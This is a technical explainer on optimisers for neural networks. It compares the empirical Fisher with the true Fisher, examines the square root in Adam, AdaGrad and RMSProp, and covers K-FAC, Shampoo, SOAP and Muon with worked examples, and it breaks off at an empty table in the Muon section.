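*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher is a poor approximation of F, despite its name. A larger sample doesn't bring it closer to F unless the model's predictions are right.

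They reply to two arguments for the empirical Fisher. The first is that it is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix and so describes curvature. It is technically a Gauss-Newton matrix, because the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on where the network ends and the loss begins, and treating the predicted probability as the network's output gives exactly the empirical Fisher. For squared error, however, that split keeps the curvature of a logarithm and discards the curvature of the exponential inside it, so the resulting matrix goes to zero as the residuals do, while the Hessian does not.

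The other argument is that the two matrices converge near a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution of labels, and enough data to find it. Large networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which makes the per-example gradients vanish. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the matrices converge either. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum for models with at least 85% accuracy and nearly right for a model with 73%, because only the less accurate model's assumptions matched the data.

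Their experiments compare the matrices as preconditioners on three small linear problems, using the whole data set at each step. On a1a, a classification task, the empirical Fisher worked well. On BreastCancer, also classification, its steps had roughly the right direction but the wrong length. On Boston, a regression task, its steps sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. These results are evidence against the empirical Fisher, but less direct evidence against Adam, which takes a square root and so avoids steps that grow as the gradient shrinks.

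Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher succeed because they adapt to noise. The empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the per-example gradients plus the outer product of their mean with itself, so dividing by it shortens steps in noisy directions. If the per-example gradients for a single weight have mean μ and variance σ², scaling them by μ²/(μ² + σ²) minimizes their mean squared distance from μ. This factor is about 0.01 for the numbers in the table above. Its denominator is the empirical Fisher, and its derivation doesn't use curvature.

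Hwang disagrees, arguing that Adam is a natural gradient method with a diagonal empirical Fisher. Hwang accepts most of the substitutions above and defends using the training labels because language models predict from a discrete set of words. Softmax usually puts most of the probability on a few words, so one observed word should represent the whole distribution fairly well. Hwang attributes the failures that Kunstner and colleagues found to continuous data. But two of their three data sets have discrete labels, and the empirical Fisher did badly on one of those two.

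Concentrated probability doesn't help in the way Hwang suggests, either. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.99. With respect to the logit, F is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while the empirical Fisher from that one label is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. The matrices agree only on average, and only if the unlikely class turns up one time in a hundred. Their agreement therefore depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, which discrete labels don't guarantee. A language model that sees mostly new text is more likely to have accurate probabilities than a network that has memorised its training set, so Hwang may be right about language models for a different reason.

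Hwang's experiments can't settle the question. FAdam, the modified Adam that Hwang derives from the theory, beat standard optimisers on a language model with a billion weights, on speech recognition (an average word error rate of 1.89% against 1.93%) and on image generation. But it changes the momentum, weight decay, ε and clipping together, and it keeps the square root, which a natural gradient method wouldn't have. Roulet and Agarwala's measurements also count against Hwang's account. A large part of v came from the squared mean gradient, which would have been only a small part if v had been built from per-example squares.

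### Correcting the empirical Fisher

In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trace the fault to the way an empirical-Fisher step with little damping lowers the loss on every example in the batch by about the same amount, η. Examples that the model already fits well have small gradients, so lowering their loss by η takes a very long step, and these examples dominate the update. This is why the step in the one-weight regression is 10 when the residual is 0.1.

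Their correction sets a target reduction in each example's loss proportional to the squared gradient with respect to the network's outputs, which shrinks as the fit improves. A Gauss-Newton step produces the same pattern of reductions. In the one-weight regression, the squared output gradient is r² = 0.01, so the step shrinks from 10 to 0.1, which is the natural step. Wu and colleagues prove that the corrected method is equivalent to the natural gradient for least-squares problems in general.

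They tested the method on fine-tuning, adapting a pretrained language model to text-classification tasks and a pretrained image model to CIFAR-100. Its steps were closer to exact natural gradient steps than those from either the empirical Fisher or a Fisher matrix estimated from one sampled label per example. Used directly as an optimiser, it reached the lowest training loss on most tasks, even compared with well-tuned versions of Adam. This is good evidence that the training labels can yield a useful natural gradient, but the setting suits the method. Fine-tuning of this kind trains only a small set of added weights, so it is practical to store a gradient for every example. The method also differs from Adam in keeping the full matrix for the batch rather than only a diagonal.

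## Why does Adam divide by a square root?

A natural gradient method would divide by v, not √v. Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?*, find it unclear how the root got into Adam and similar optimisers. Hinton and colleagues used the root in RMSProp because it worked better with a fixed learning rate. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) remarks that people tend to dismiss the question. The oldest argument for the root comes from AdaGrad and doesn't involve the Fisher matrix.

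### The root in AdaGrad

AdaGrad's designers wanted a guarantee that would hold for any sequence of convex losses, one per step. (A convex loss never falls below any of its tangent lines.) Take a fixed metric M and steps of −ηM⁻¹g, and let d be the difference between the starting weights and the best fixed weights. Each step changes the squared distance to the best weights, measured by M. Adding up these changes gives

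total excess loss ≤ (1/2η) dᵀMd + (η/2) Σ gᵀM⁻¹g,

where the sum runs over all steps and the excess is relative to the best fixed weights. A large M makes the starting distance expensive, and a small M makes every step long and risky.

Suppose no weight starts further than D from its best value. For a diagonal M, dᵀMd is then at most D² tr(M), where the trace tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries. With η = D, the bound is D/2 times

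**Σ gᵀM⁻¹g + tr(M).**

A weight with diagonal entry m and summed squared gradients u contributes u/m + m to the sum being minimised. The derivative, 1 − u/m², is zero at m = √u, so the best diagonal metric is diag(√u), which is the one AdaGrad uses. The same minimisation over all metrics gives the square root of the sum of the matrices ggᵀ, as in the full-matrix AdaGrad of Duchi and colleagues.

For example, if one weight receives a gradient of size 1 on each of 100 steps and another on only one of them, the entries of u are 100 and 1. With M = diag(10, 1), the expression is 22. The best multiple of the identity gives 28.4, and so does the best multiple of diag(100, 1), which divides by u itself. By this measure, dividing by u is no better than not adapting at all. This is true for any u, because if M is proportional to uᵖ, the expression at the best multiple is 2√(Σuᵖ · Σu¹⁻ᵖ), which is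 the same for p and 1 − p. It is lowest at p = ½, which corresponds to dividing by the square root.

Because u isn't known in advance, AdaGrad uses the running sum, which at most doubles the first term of the expression. The guarantee covers the worst case and assumes nothing about curvature. Lin and colleagues, citing 2006 work by Hazan and others, point out that a better guarantee is available without the root when the losses are known to curve upwards everywhere by some minimum amount. RMSProp and Adam keep the root but replace the sum with a moving average, and they train networks whose losses aren't convex, so AdaGrad's guarantee doesn't apply to either method.

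### The units of the loss and of the weights

If the loss is multiplied by ten, every gradient grows tenfold and v grows a hundredfold, so g/√v stays the same but g/v becomes ten times smaller. Such rescaling is common in practice because some code sums the loss over a minibatch and some averages it. Newton's method needs no root because the gradient and the Hessian both grow tenfold, whereas the squared gradient grows too fast to stand in for curvature without one.

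However, the root makes the update depend on how the model is parameterized. Lin and colleagues show this with the loss ½a² at a = 2, where the gradient is 2. With v equal to the current squared gradient and η = 1, the rooted step is 1 and moves a to 1. If we instead write a = 2b and train b, b starts at 1 with gradient 4. The rooted step is still 1, which moves b to 0 and so a to 0. Without the root, a moves from 2 to 1.5 and b moves from 1 to 0.75, which also gives a = 1.5.

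The table shows how the two changes of units affect the step for three powers of v. The second change, b′ = 10b, is the one that slowed plain gradient descent earlier.

| Divide the gradient by | Loss multiplied by 10 | Weight rescaled as b′ = 10b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain descent) | 10 times longer | 100 times shorter |
| √v | unchanged | 10 times shorter |
| v | 10 times shorter | unchanged |

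No power of v makes the step independent of both the loss's scale and the weights' units. *Remove that Square Root* (Choudhury, Tupitsa et al., 2024) calls a method scale-free if rescaling the loss doesn't affect it, and scale-invariant if rescaling the input features doesn't. In a linear model, rescaling a feature changes the units of its weight. The natural gradient is invariant to the weights' units because of F, and it requires the loss to be a negative log-probability, which fixes the loss's units.

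### The sign of the gradient, shortened by noise

Adam's step takes a simple form when its two averages have the same constant β, and the bias corrections and ε are left out. Write b for the average gradient. Subtracting b² from v leaves a quantity σ², which follows the rule

σ² ← βσ² + β(1 − β)(b − g)²,

where b on the right is the average before the current gradient g enters it. So σ² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance, and v = b² + σ². Adam's step before the learning rate is then

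**b/√v = sign(b) / √(1 + σ²/b²).**

Orvieto and Gower (2025) derive this form in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* and prove that the variance interpretation is exact only when the two constants are equal. Without noise, every weight moves by η, whatever the size of its gradient. The step shrinks to 0.71η when the noise is as large as the mean gradient, and to about 0.1η when the noise is ten times as large. In the noiseless case the metric is diag(|b|), which is unrelated to curvature.

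Orvieto and Gower tested how much of Adam's success comes from the sign alone by comparing it with Signum, which moves every weight by η in the direction given by the sign of its momentum. They trained language models of 160 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens, with 70 runs to tune Signum and 200 to tune Adam. Signum reached a perplexity of 23.23 and Adam 21.86, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and lower is better. Signum closed 96% of the gap between gradient descent with momentum and Adam, but Adam matched Signum's result with three quarters of the training budget. The noise factor accounts for the remaining difference. Replacing σ² with a fixed constant gave little or no improvement over Signum, so the estimate of σ² has to vary between weights and over time.

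Setting the two constants equal simplifies the algebra, and at batch sizes from 128 to 512 it raises perplexity by at most 0.3 points compared with the best pair Orvieto and Gower found. For language models, 0.9 and 0.95 are now more common than the 0.9 and 0.999 that Kingma and Ba suggested. Orvieto and Gower also show that b and σ² are the estimates obtained by fitting a slowly changing normal distribution to the gradients. They concede that this doesn't explain why Adam should combine the two estimates in this particular quotient.

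One reason to divide by √v applies near stationary points, where the mean gradient vanishes and v mostly measures noise. Suppose the gradient noise in two weights has standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Dividing by √v gives both a standard deviation of 1, while dividing by v gives 1 and 100. According to *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2019), equalising the noise helps the optimiser leave saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions, because the noise then pushes equally hard in every direction.

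### Training without the root

Lin and colleagues built a version of RMSProp without the root. With n examples in a minibatch, it computes

1. v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ng²
2. w ← w − ηg/v

The factor n corrects for averaging the loss over n examples instead of summing it. Averaging divides the curvature by n but the squared gradient by n², so multiplying the squared gradient by n makes the two scale alike. Lin and colleagues also start v at 1, which makes the early steps close to plain gradient descent. If v started at zero, a first gradient of 0.01 with β₂ = 0.999 and n = 1 would give a step of 100,000η.

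They argue that ng² estimates the Fisher diagonal, because the gradients of different examples are independent when the model supplies the labels, so the cross terms average to zero. With training labels, the cross terms remain whenever the mean gradient isn't zero. For a weight whose per-example gradients have mean μ and variance σ², the expected value of ng² is nμ² + σ². In the earlier example with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, where F = 1, that is 1.1 at a batch size of 10 but 11 at a batch size of 1,000. So ng² matches F only while nμ² is small compared with σ². In that case the rootless v doesn't depend on the batch size, so the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch, as in plain descent. Adam instead follows the square-root rule, which Malladi, Lyu and colleagues derived theoretically.

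The rooted methods did better in the first experiments, which used the training setup of 2012, with a fixed learning rate, v starting at zero and no factor n. The results changed under a modern setup, with a learning rate that varies over training and a random search of 200 runs to tune the methods. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark with 100 classes, rootless RMSProp closed the gap in test error between adaptive methods and plain stochastic gradient descent on two convolutional networks, ResNet34 and DenseNet121. On ImageWoof, a ten-class benchmark of dog breeds, it matched the rooted methods on two newer vision models, SwinViT and FocalNet. It also worked well on a small recurrent language model and a graph network.

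Lin and colleagues conclude that per-weight scaling matters as much as the sign, since their method uses this scaling but doesn't follow the sign. Orvieto and Gower's result suggests the opposite, because Signum keeps only the sign and gets most of the way to Adam's performance. However, the tasks differ, and the 2024 tests include no large transformer language model. For that case, Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on rootless methods that clip their updates. Clipping limits how far a weight can move in one step, as the root does.

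Rootless steps are usually criticised for exploding near a minimum, as they did in the earlier one-weight regression. A moving average reduces this problem. At β₂ = 0.999, v can fall by at most 0.1% per step, so g/v shrinks as long as the gradient falls faster than that. If the gradient falls more slowly, the step still grows, and the optimiser needs damping or a decreasing learning rate. With minibatches and a constant learning rate, rootless RMSProp did well on BreastCancer and Boston, two of the problems Kunstner and colleagues had used to criticise the empirical Fisher.

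AdaGrad sums all the squared gradients so far, so dropping the root causes the opposite problem, and the steps shrink too fast. If every gradient has size 1, the step at time t is η/√t with the root and η/t without it. After 10,000 steps, the weight has moved about 199η with the root and less than 10η without it. Choudhury and colleagues therefore multiply the rootless step by a factor that grows during training. Their optimiser, KATE, beat AdaGrad and matched or beat Adam on logistic regression, image classification and text classification.

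Taking the square root of a diagonal metric requires almost no computation. For the matrix metrics of optimisers such as Shampoo, it requires a numerically delicate calculation in high precision. Lin and colleagues developed a version of Shampoo that uses no roots or matrix inverses. It ran in 16-bit arithmetic and trained vision models about twice as fast as the original.

### Adam against Gauss-Newton

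If the square root is a flaw in an approximate second-order method, dividing by the true curvature should beat Adam. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the basis and the divisor separately. An optimiser can rescale individual weights, or it can first rotate the gradient so that each coordinate lies along an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix. In either basis, it can divide by the root of the average squared gradient, as Adam does, by the corresponding diagonal entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix (GN), or by the root of that entry (√GN). They compared these choices using noiseless full-batch gradients and gradients from single examples.

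| Basis | Full-batch gradients | Single-example gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Adam can beat GN | Adam behaves like √GN, which can beat GN or lose to it |
| Eigenvectors | Adam can beat GN on a non-convex problem | Adam behaves like √GN, and GN is at least as good |

The right-hand column, which the paper proves for linear regression, shows what the root does when noise dominates. The gradient from one example is the residual times the input. For normally distributed inputs, the average squared gradient is between one and three times the product of the mean squared residual and the curvature. So √v is roughly proportional to the square root of the curvature.

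Dividing by the square root of the curvature corrects only part of the imbalance between directions. With curvatures of 100 and 1, dividing by the root leaves 10 and 1, while dividing by the curvature leaves 1 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove a convergence bound for single-example gradients in which the number of steps scales with the sum of the remaining curvatures divided by the smallest of them. That ratio is 101 for plain descent, 11 when dividing by the root and 2 when dividing by the curvature.

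When the weights' effects overlap, dividing by the square root of the diagonal can happen to work better than dividing by the diagonal itself. Suppose 100 weights each have curvature 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, and two other weights have curvature 625 and a correlation of 0.99. Dividing by the diagonal gives a condition number of 5,050, and dividing by its root gives 202. The correlations make the large group steep in one direction and the pair nearly flat in another. The diagonal doesn't capture this, but the root leaves a factor of 25 on the pair that happens to offset it. Liu and colleagues confirmed in a five-weight simulation that √GN can converge faster than GN, with both large and small batches.

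On a classification problem with d categories, Adam beats Gauss-Newton even with no noise and in the correct basis. Each category i has one weight θᵢ, which starts at 1/√d, and the model's logit for it is θᵢ². The true probability of a positive label is between 0.6 and 0.8. The gradient for a weight is proportional to θᵢ and the Gauss-Newton curvature is proportional to θᵢ², so their ratio is huge when θᵢ is small. At d = 2,048 and a true probability of 0.7, the first Gauss-Newton step with learning rate η = 1 would move the weight from 0.02 to about 18, when its best value is 0.92. A learning rate small enough to prevent this overshoot is too small near the optimum, where η = 1 would be ideal. Damping also shrinks the first step, but it slows learning for rare categories.

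With full-batch gradients, Adam follows the sign of the gradient, so the first step has length η however small the curvature is. Halving η every few steps then brings Adam to any accuracy in a number of steps that doesn't depend on d. Liu and colleagues prove that Gauss-Newton can need up to about √d times as many steps when some categories are much more common than others. The proof assumes that the learning rate never rises during training, so it doesn't cover an optimiser that searches for the best step size at every step.

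Their experiments support both parts of the theory on small models. With full batches and the eigenvector basis, Adam converged faster than GN on the 2,048-category problem and on a transformer regression task. With small batches, Adam and √GN performed similarly in both bases on four tasks for networks with one hidden layer, including CIFAR-10 classification. Liu and colleagues expect this similarity to hold in large-scale training, since noise tends to outgrow the mean gradient during training, but they haven't tested it.

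## What do K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP keep that Adam discards?

Adam's diagonal metric leaves out how the effects of different weights overlap. K-FAC (2015), Shampoo (2018) and SOAP (2024) keep part of that information. Because weights come in matrices, all three can store one set of correlations among a layer's inputs and another among its outputs, instead of a correlation for every pair of weights.

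### Rotating a two-weight problem

Take the loss L(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²) again, starting from (1, 1), where the gradient is (100, 1). If v equals the current squared gradient, (10,000, 1), then dividing the gradient by √v gives (1, 1), and one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum.

In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (b − a)/√2, the same loss has gradient (71.4, −70.0), and v is about (5,100, 4,900). Dividing the gradient by √v gives (1, −1). In the original coordinates, this step moves a by 1.41η and doesn't move b. The step is almost parallel to the plain gradient because the two entries of v are nearly equal.

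In the rotated coordinates, both diagonal entries of the curvature matrix are 50.5 and its off-diagonal entries are −49.5. The hundredfold difference in curvature between the steep and flat directions now appears only in the off-diagonal entries, which a diagonal metric drops. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the path of plain gradient descent or of the natural gradient.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates to its squaring of individual gradient entries, because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. Only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves Adam's path unchanged. Singh tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that score how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. These scores depend on two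 weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the model's predictions. Under gradient descent, a model and its rotated copy stayed equivalent throughout training. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%.

Coordinate dependence isn't always a handicap, since the usual coordinates might suit Adam. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated the gradient, ran Adam on the result and rotated the step back. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that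 a rotated GPT-2 trains much worse.

Maes and colleagues found that random rotation made the entries of v more alike, as in the two-weight example, leaving Adam with less to adapt to. But rotating only among the weights that feed a single output did no harm. The usual coordinates are therefore better for Adam than random ones, though better ones may exist.

### K-FAC

K-FAC stands for Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, designed it to approximate the natural gradient. Their derivation starts from the form of a layer's gradient. If the layer computes Wx, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, then the chain rule gives, for one example,

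G = δxᵀ.

The derivative for the weight from input j to output i is δᵢxⱼ. The entry of the Fisher matrix for that weight and the weight from input l to output k is therefore the average of δᵢxⱼδₖxₗ. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

**E[xⱼxₗ δᵢδₖ] ≈ E[xⱼxₗ] E[δᵢδₖ].**

For the whole layer, this gives F ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[xxᵀ] is the second moment of the inputs and S = E[δδᵀ] is the second moment of the output gradients. The Kronecker product A ⊗ S is a grid of copies of S, with the copy in row j and column l multiplied by the corresponding entry of A. Multiplying a weight change D by this metric gives SDA, so the metric-weighted step solves SDA = −ηG:

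**D = −η S⁻¹GA⁻¹.**

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Fisher matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes. The factors A and S have 10⁶ entries each and together take up eight megabytes. Inverting the block would take around 10¹⁸ operations, while inverting both factors takes around 2 × 10⁹.

K-FAC's approximation assumes that products of inputs are independent of products of output gradients. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and don't expect it to hold exactly in any realistic case. Because K-FAC draws labels from the model, the average output gradient is zero for every input, so inputs and output gradients are uncorrelated. If they were also jointly normal, they would be independent and the approximation would be exact. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Martens and Grosse found that the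 approximation captured the coarse structure of F.

K-FAC's estimate of the Fisher information F can be badly wrong when the model is more confident on some inputs than on others. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a single weight of 0.5 and sees the inputs 1 and 10 equally often. For each input x, F is x²p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability. K-FAC multiplies the average of x², 50.5, by the average of p(1−p), 0.121, and gets 6.1. The true average of the product is 0.45, because the model is nearly certain about the larger input, so K-FAC's step is about 14 times too short.

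The simpler form of K-FAC also ignores correlations between layers. Martens and Grosse justify this by looking at the inverse of F, which is what the step uses. An entry of the inverse is large only if one weight's gradient helps predict another's when all the other gradients are known. Gradients from the same layer help most, followed by those from adjacent layers. In their test network, the inverse was concentrated in the blocks for same and adjacent layers, although F itself was not. A second version of K-FAC keeps the correlations between adjacent layers but needs some extra computation.

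Unlike Adam, K-FAC without damping doesn't depend on the coordinates of a layer's inputs. Suppose we replace the input x with Tx for some invertible matrix T and compensate by replacing W with WT⁻¹. The gradient G becomes GTᵀ and A becomes TATᵀ, so the new step is the old one times T⁻¹ and changes the layer's output by the same amount as the old step did. The same holds for the coordinates of the outputs.

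K-FAC captures correlations between weights, but its scale for each weight is cruder than Adam's. A and S are symmetric, so for the layer above they contain about a million distinct numbers, the same as Adam's v. However, K-FAC estimates each weight's diagonal entry of F as Aⱼⱼ times Sᵢᵢ, so all million diagonal entries come from only 2,000 numbers.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists uses of K-FAC beyond training, including model pruning and tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

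### Shampoo

Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, started from full-matrix AdaGrad instead of the Fisher matrix. Shampoo replaces AdaGrad's sum of the matrices ggᵀ with two small matrices, one for the outputs and one for the inputs. The original method added up their terms, but current versions use moving averages:

1. L ← β₂L + (1−β₂)GGᵀ
2. R ← β₂R + (1−β₂)GᵀG
3. W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

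A fractional power of such a matrix keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. L and R resemble K-FAC's S and A because, for a single example, GGᵀ is δδᵀ times the squared length of x, and GᵀG is xxᵀ times the squared length of δ. Unlike K-FAC, Shampoo needs only the gradient, so it doesn't draw labels from the model, and it works on any weight matrix without a separate derivation for each type of layer.

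Shampoo's power of ¼ comes from an upper bound on AdaGrad's sum. Gupta and colleagues show that, up to a constant that depends on the rank of G, ggᵀ is no larger than I ⊗ GGᵀ and no larger than GᵀG ⊗ I, meaning that it never gives a step a greater length than either of them does. Combining the two bounds by a geometric mean and adding up over steps bounds AdaGrad's sum by R^(1/2) ⊗ L^(1/2). AdaGrad's metric is the square root of its sum, so Shampoo's metric is R^(1/4) ⊗ L^(1/4). An upper bound is enough for a guarantee on convex losses, even if it isn't a close approximation, because it prevents dangerously long steps in any direction.

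### The square of Shampoo's approximation

In *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024) asked which Kronecker product is closest to E[ggᵀ]. This matrix is AdaGrad's matrix, up to a constant, if the average is over past steps, and the Fisher matrix if it is over single examples with labels drawn from the model. The answer therefore applies whether Shampoo is motivated as an approximation to AdaGrad or to the Fisher matrix.

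They rearrange the entries of E[ggᵀ] into a table with a row for each pair of outputs and a column for each pair of inputs. If E[ggᵀ] is a Kronecker product, each entry of this table is a number for its row times a number for its column. The best Kronecker product thus corresponds to the best approximation of the table by such products, and a standard algorithm called power iteration finds it by repeating

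L ← E[GRGᵀ] and R ← E[GᵀLG].

If the search for the best Kronecker-product approximation of E[ggᵀ] starts with identity matrices on the right-hand sides, the first round gives Shampoo's matrices, L = E[GGᵀ] and R = E[GᵀG]. The resulting approximation, R ⊗ L, is the square of the R^(1/2) ⊗ L^(1/2) in Shampoo's derivation. If E[ggᵀ] is exactly a Kronecker product, it equals R ⊗ L divided by the trace of L.

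Suppose the entries of a 2 × 2 gradient are independent with mean zero, and their mean squares are 10,000 and 100 in the first row and 100 and 1 in the second. Then L and R are both diag(10,100, 101). Dividing the diagonal of R ⊗ L by the trace of L, 10,201, gives 10,000, 100, 100 and 1, which are exactly the mean squares. The diagonal of R^(1/2) ⊗ L^(1/2) has the proportions 100, 10, 10 and 1, which are much more even than those of the mean squares.

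Shampoo's original step therefore divides by roughly the fourth root of E[ggᵀ], whereas Adam divides by the square root of its diagonal. In the example, the original step typically leaves the largest entry ten times the size of the smallest. Using L^(−1/2)GR^(−1/2) instead makes them equal. Anil and colleagues had already found in 2020 that the power of ½ trained networks better. Morwani and colleagues point out that their result makes little practical difference, because people tune the power anyway.

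In the experiments, a single round came very close to the best Kronecker product on several data sets and architectures. The gap was larger for some vision transformers, where even the best Kronecker product fitted poorly. With training labels, the approximation of the Fisher matrix stayed good throughout training at a batch size of 1 but deteriorated at 256. The mean gradient dominates GGᵀ when batches are large, as it does Adam's v.

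### SOAP

Shampoo, like K-FAC, has only a coarse scale for each weight. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, show how coarse by rotating the gradient. Let the columns of Q_L and Q_R be the eigenvectors of L and R, and let G′ = Q_LᵀGQ_R. The eigenvalues of L are then the average sums of squares of the rows of G′, and those of R are the average sums of squares of its columns. Shampoo with the power of ½ and the trace correction divides each entry of G′ by the square root of

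(row sum × column sum) / total.

Adafactor, a memory-saving variant of Adam, uses the same formula to estimate v from its row and column sums. Shampoo is therefore Adafactor in rotated coordinates, at least when the averages are exact.

The formula can be far off. If the mean squares of G′ are 100 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 50 in the second, the formula gives 67 and 34 in the first row and 34 and 17 in the second. This makes the steps for the two entries whose mean square is 1 nearly six times too small.

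SOAP runs Adam in the rotated coordinates instead, with a separate average v′ for every entry:

1. G′ = Q_LᵀGQ_R
2. v′ ← β₂v′ + (1−β₂)G′²
3. N = Q_LᵀBQ_R / √v′, entry by entry
4. W ← W − η Q_L N Q_Rᵀ

SOAP updates L and R at every step, as Shampoo does, but recomputes their eigenvectors, Q_L and Q_R, only occasionally, because that step takes the most computation. If Q_L and Q_R are identity matrices, SOAP is the same as Adam. Vyas and colleagues use the identity for very large dimensions, such as the vocabulary of a language model.

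With exact eigenvectors, SOAP no longer depends on the coordinates of a layer's inputs or outputs. If we rotate those coordinates, Q_L and Q_R rotate with them and G′ stays the same. Eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are unique except for their order and signs, which don't affect the final update. A rotation of the weights that isn't a combination of input and output rotations can still change the update. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) extends a related analysis to Shampoo and SOAP.

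Maes and colleagues provide separate evidence that such coordinates suit Adam. GPT-2 trained faster when they rotated each layer's gradient using the U and V of its singular value decomposition, recomputed every 200 steps.

Eigenvectors that lag behind the gradient can destabilise training. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA report, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained language models with very large batches. Standard SOAP refreshes the eigenvectors about every ten steps, without using the current gradient. This caused loss spikes that eventually died away in a model with 621 million weights, but training diverged with 8 billion weights. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the spikes.

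*Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) treats Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as approximations of the same matrix. In the notes *Matrix Optimizers*, Frans calls the corresponding metric, E[ggᵀ]^(1/2), the whitening metric. Unlike the other three, K-FAC takes no square root and uses labels sampled from the model's own predictions.

| Optimiser | Stand-in for a layer's full matrix | Averages stored for 1,000 × 1,000 weights | Divides the gradient by |
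|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Diagonal | 1 million | Square root |
| K-FAC | A ⊗ S | 2 million | The matrix itself |
| Shampoo | R ⊗ L, rescaled | 2 million | Fourth root originally, often the square root now |
| SOAP | Diagonal in the eigenvectors of L and R | 3 million | Square root |

These counts leave out momentum and, for SOAP, another two million numbers for the eigenvectors.

### Shampoo without averaging

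Without averaging, Adam's step is just the sign of each gradient entry. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, work out the equivalent for Shampoo. Let G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values (S already stands for one of K-FAC's factors). With L = GGᵀ and R = GᵀG, and assuming that G is square and invertible,

- L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ
- R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ

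and therefore

**L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ.**

When Shampoo's statistics come from a single gradient matrix G, its step is the polar factor of G, which has the same singular vectors as G but with every singular value set to one. For example, if G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its singular values are 3 and 1 and its polar factor is the identity matrix. Adam's sign matrix has 1 in every position, so its singular values are 2 and 0. By making the entries equal in size, Adam loses the weaker direction, which Shampoo scales to match the stronger one.

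The collapse depends on the power of ¼. With the power of ½ and the trace correction, the step is a constant times UΣ⁻¹Vᵀ, so the directions with the largest singular values get the smallest steps. In the example, the singular values 3 and 1 become about 1.05 and 3.16. The argument for the power of ½ doesn't apply because a single gradient's ggᵀ usually isn't close to a Kronecker product. L and R each correct for the same singular values, so the correction is applied twice.

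Khona and colleagues show that SOAP without averaging also gives the polar factor. In that case G′ is Σ, and Adam without memory sets each nonzero diagonal entry to 1.

When L and R are averaged over past gradients, Shampoo and SOAP take a shorter step in a direction where those gradients were large, even if the current gradient there is small. Muon instead uses the polar factor of the momentum matrix, without L and R, which gives every direction the same step size.

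## What does Muon do to a gradient, and which norm does it follow?

Muon approximates the polar factor UVᵀ of its momentum matrix B using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Unlike Shampoo and SOAP, it stores only B. The exact polar factor is the direction of steepest descent if we measure the size of a weight change by its spectral norm.

### The algorithm

Keller Jordan and six colleagues published Muon in 2024. For each weight matrix, one step is

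1. B ← βB + G
2. X ← B/‖B‖_F
3. X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, five times
4. W ← W − ηX

The Frobenius norm ‖B‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. So after line 2, no singular value of X is larger than 1. Line 3 is a Newton-Schulz iteration, a type of method from around 1970, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

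To see what line 3 does, write X = UΣVᵀ. Because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices,

XXᵀX = UΣVᵀ VΣUᵀ UΣVᵀ = UΣ³Vᵀ,

and in the same way (XXᵀ)²X = UΣ⁵Vᵀ. One pass through line 3 therefore gives

**U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ.**

The singular vectors stay the same, and each singular value σ becomes aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵, whatever the other singular values are. In the polar factor every singular value is 1, so the problem comes down to finding a polynomial that, applied repeatedly, brings numbers between 0 and 1 close to 1. Muon's polynomial does this to four starting values:

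| Start | After 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
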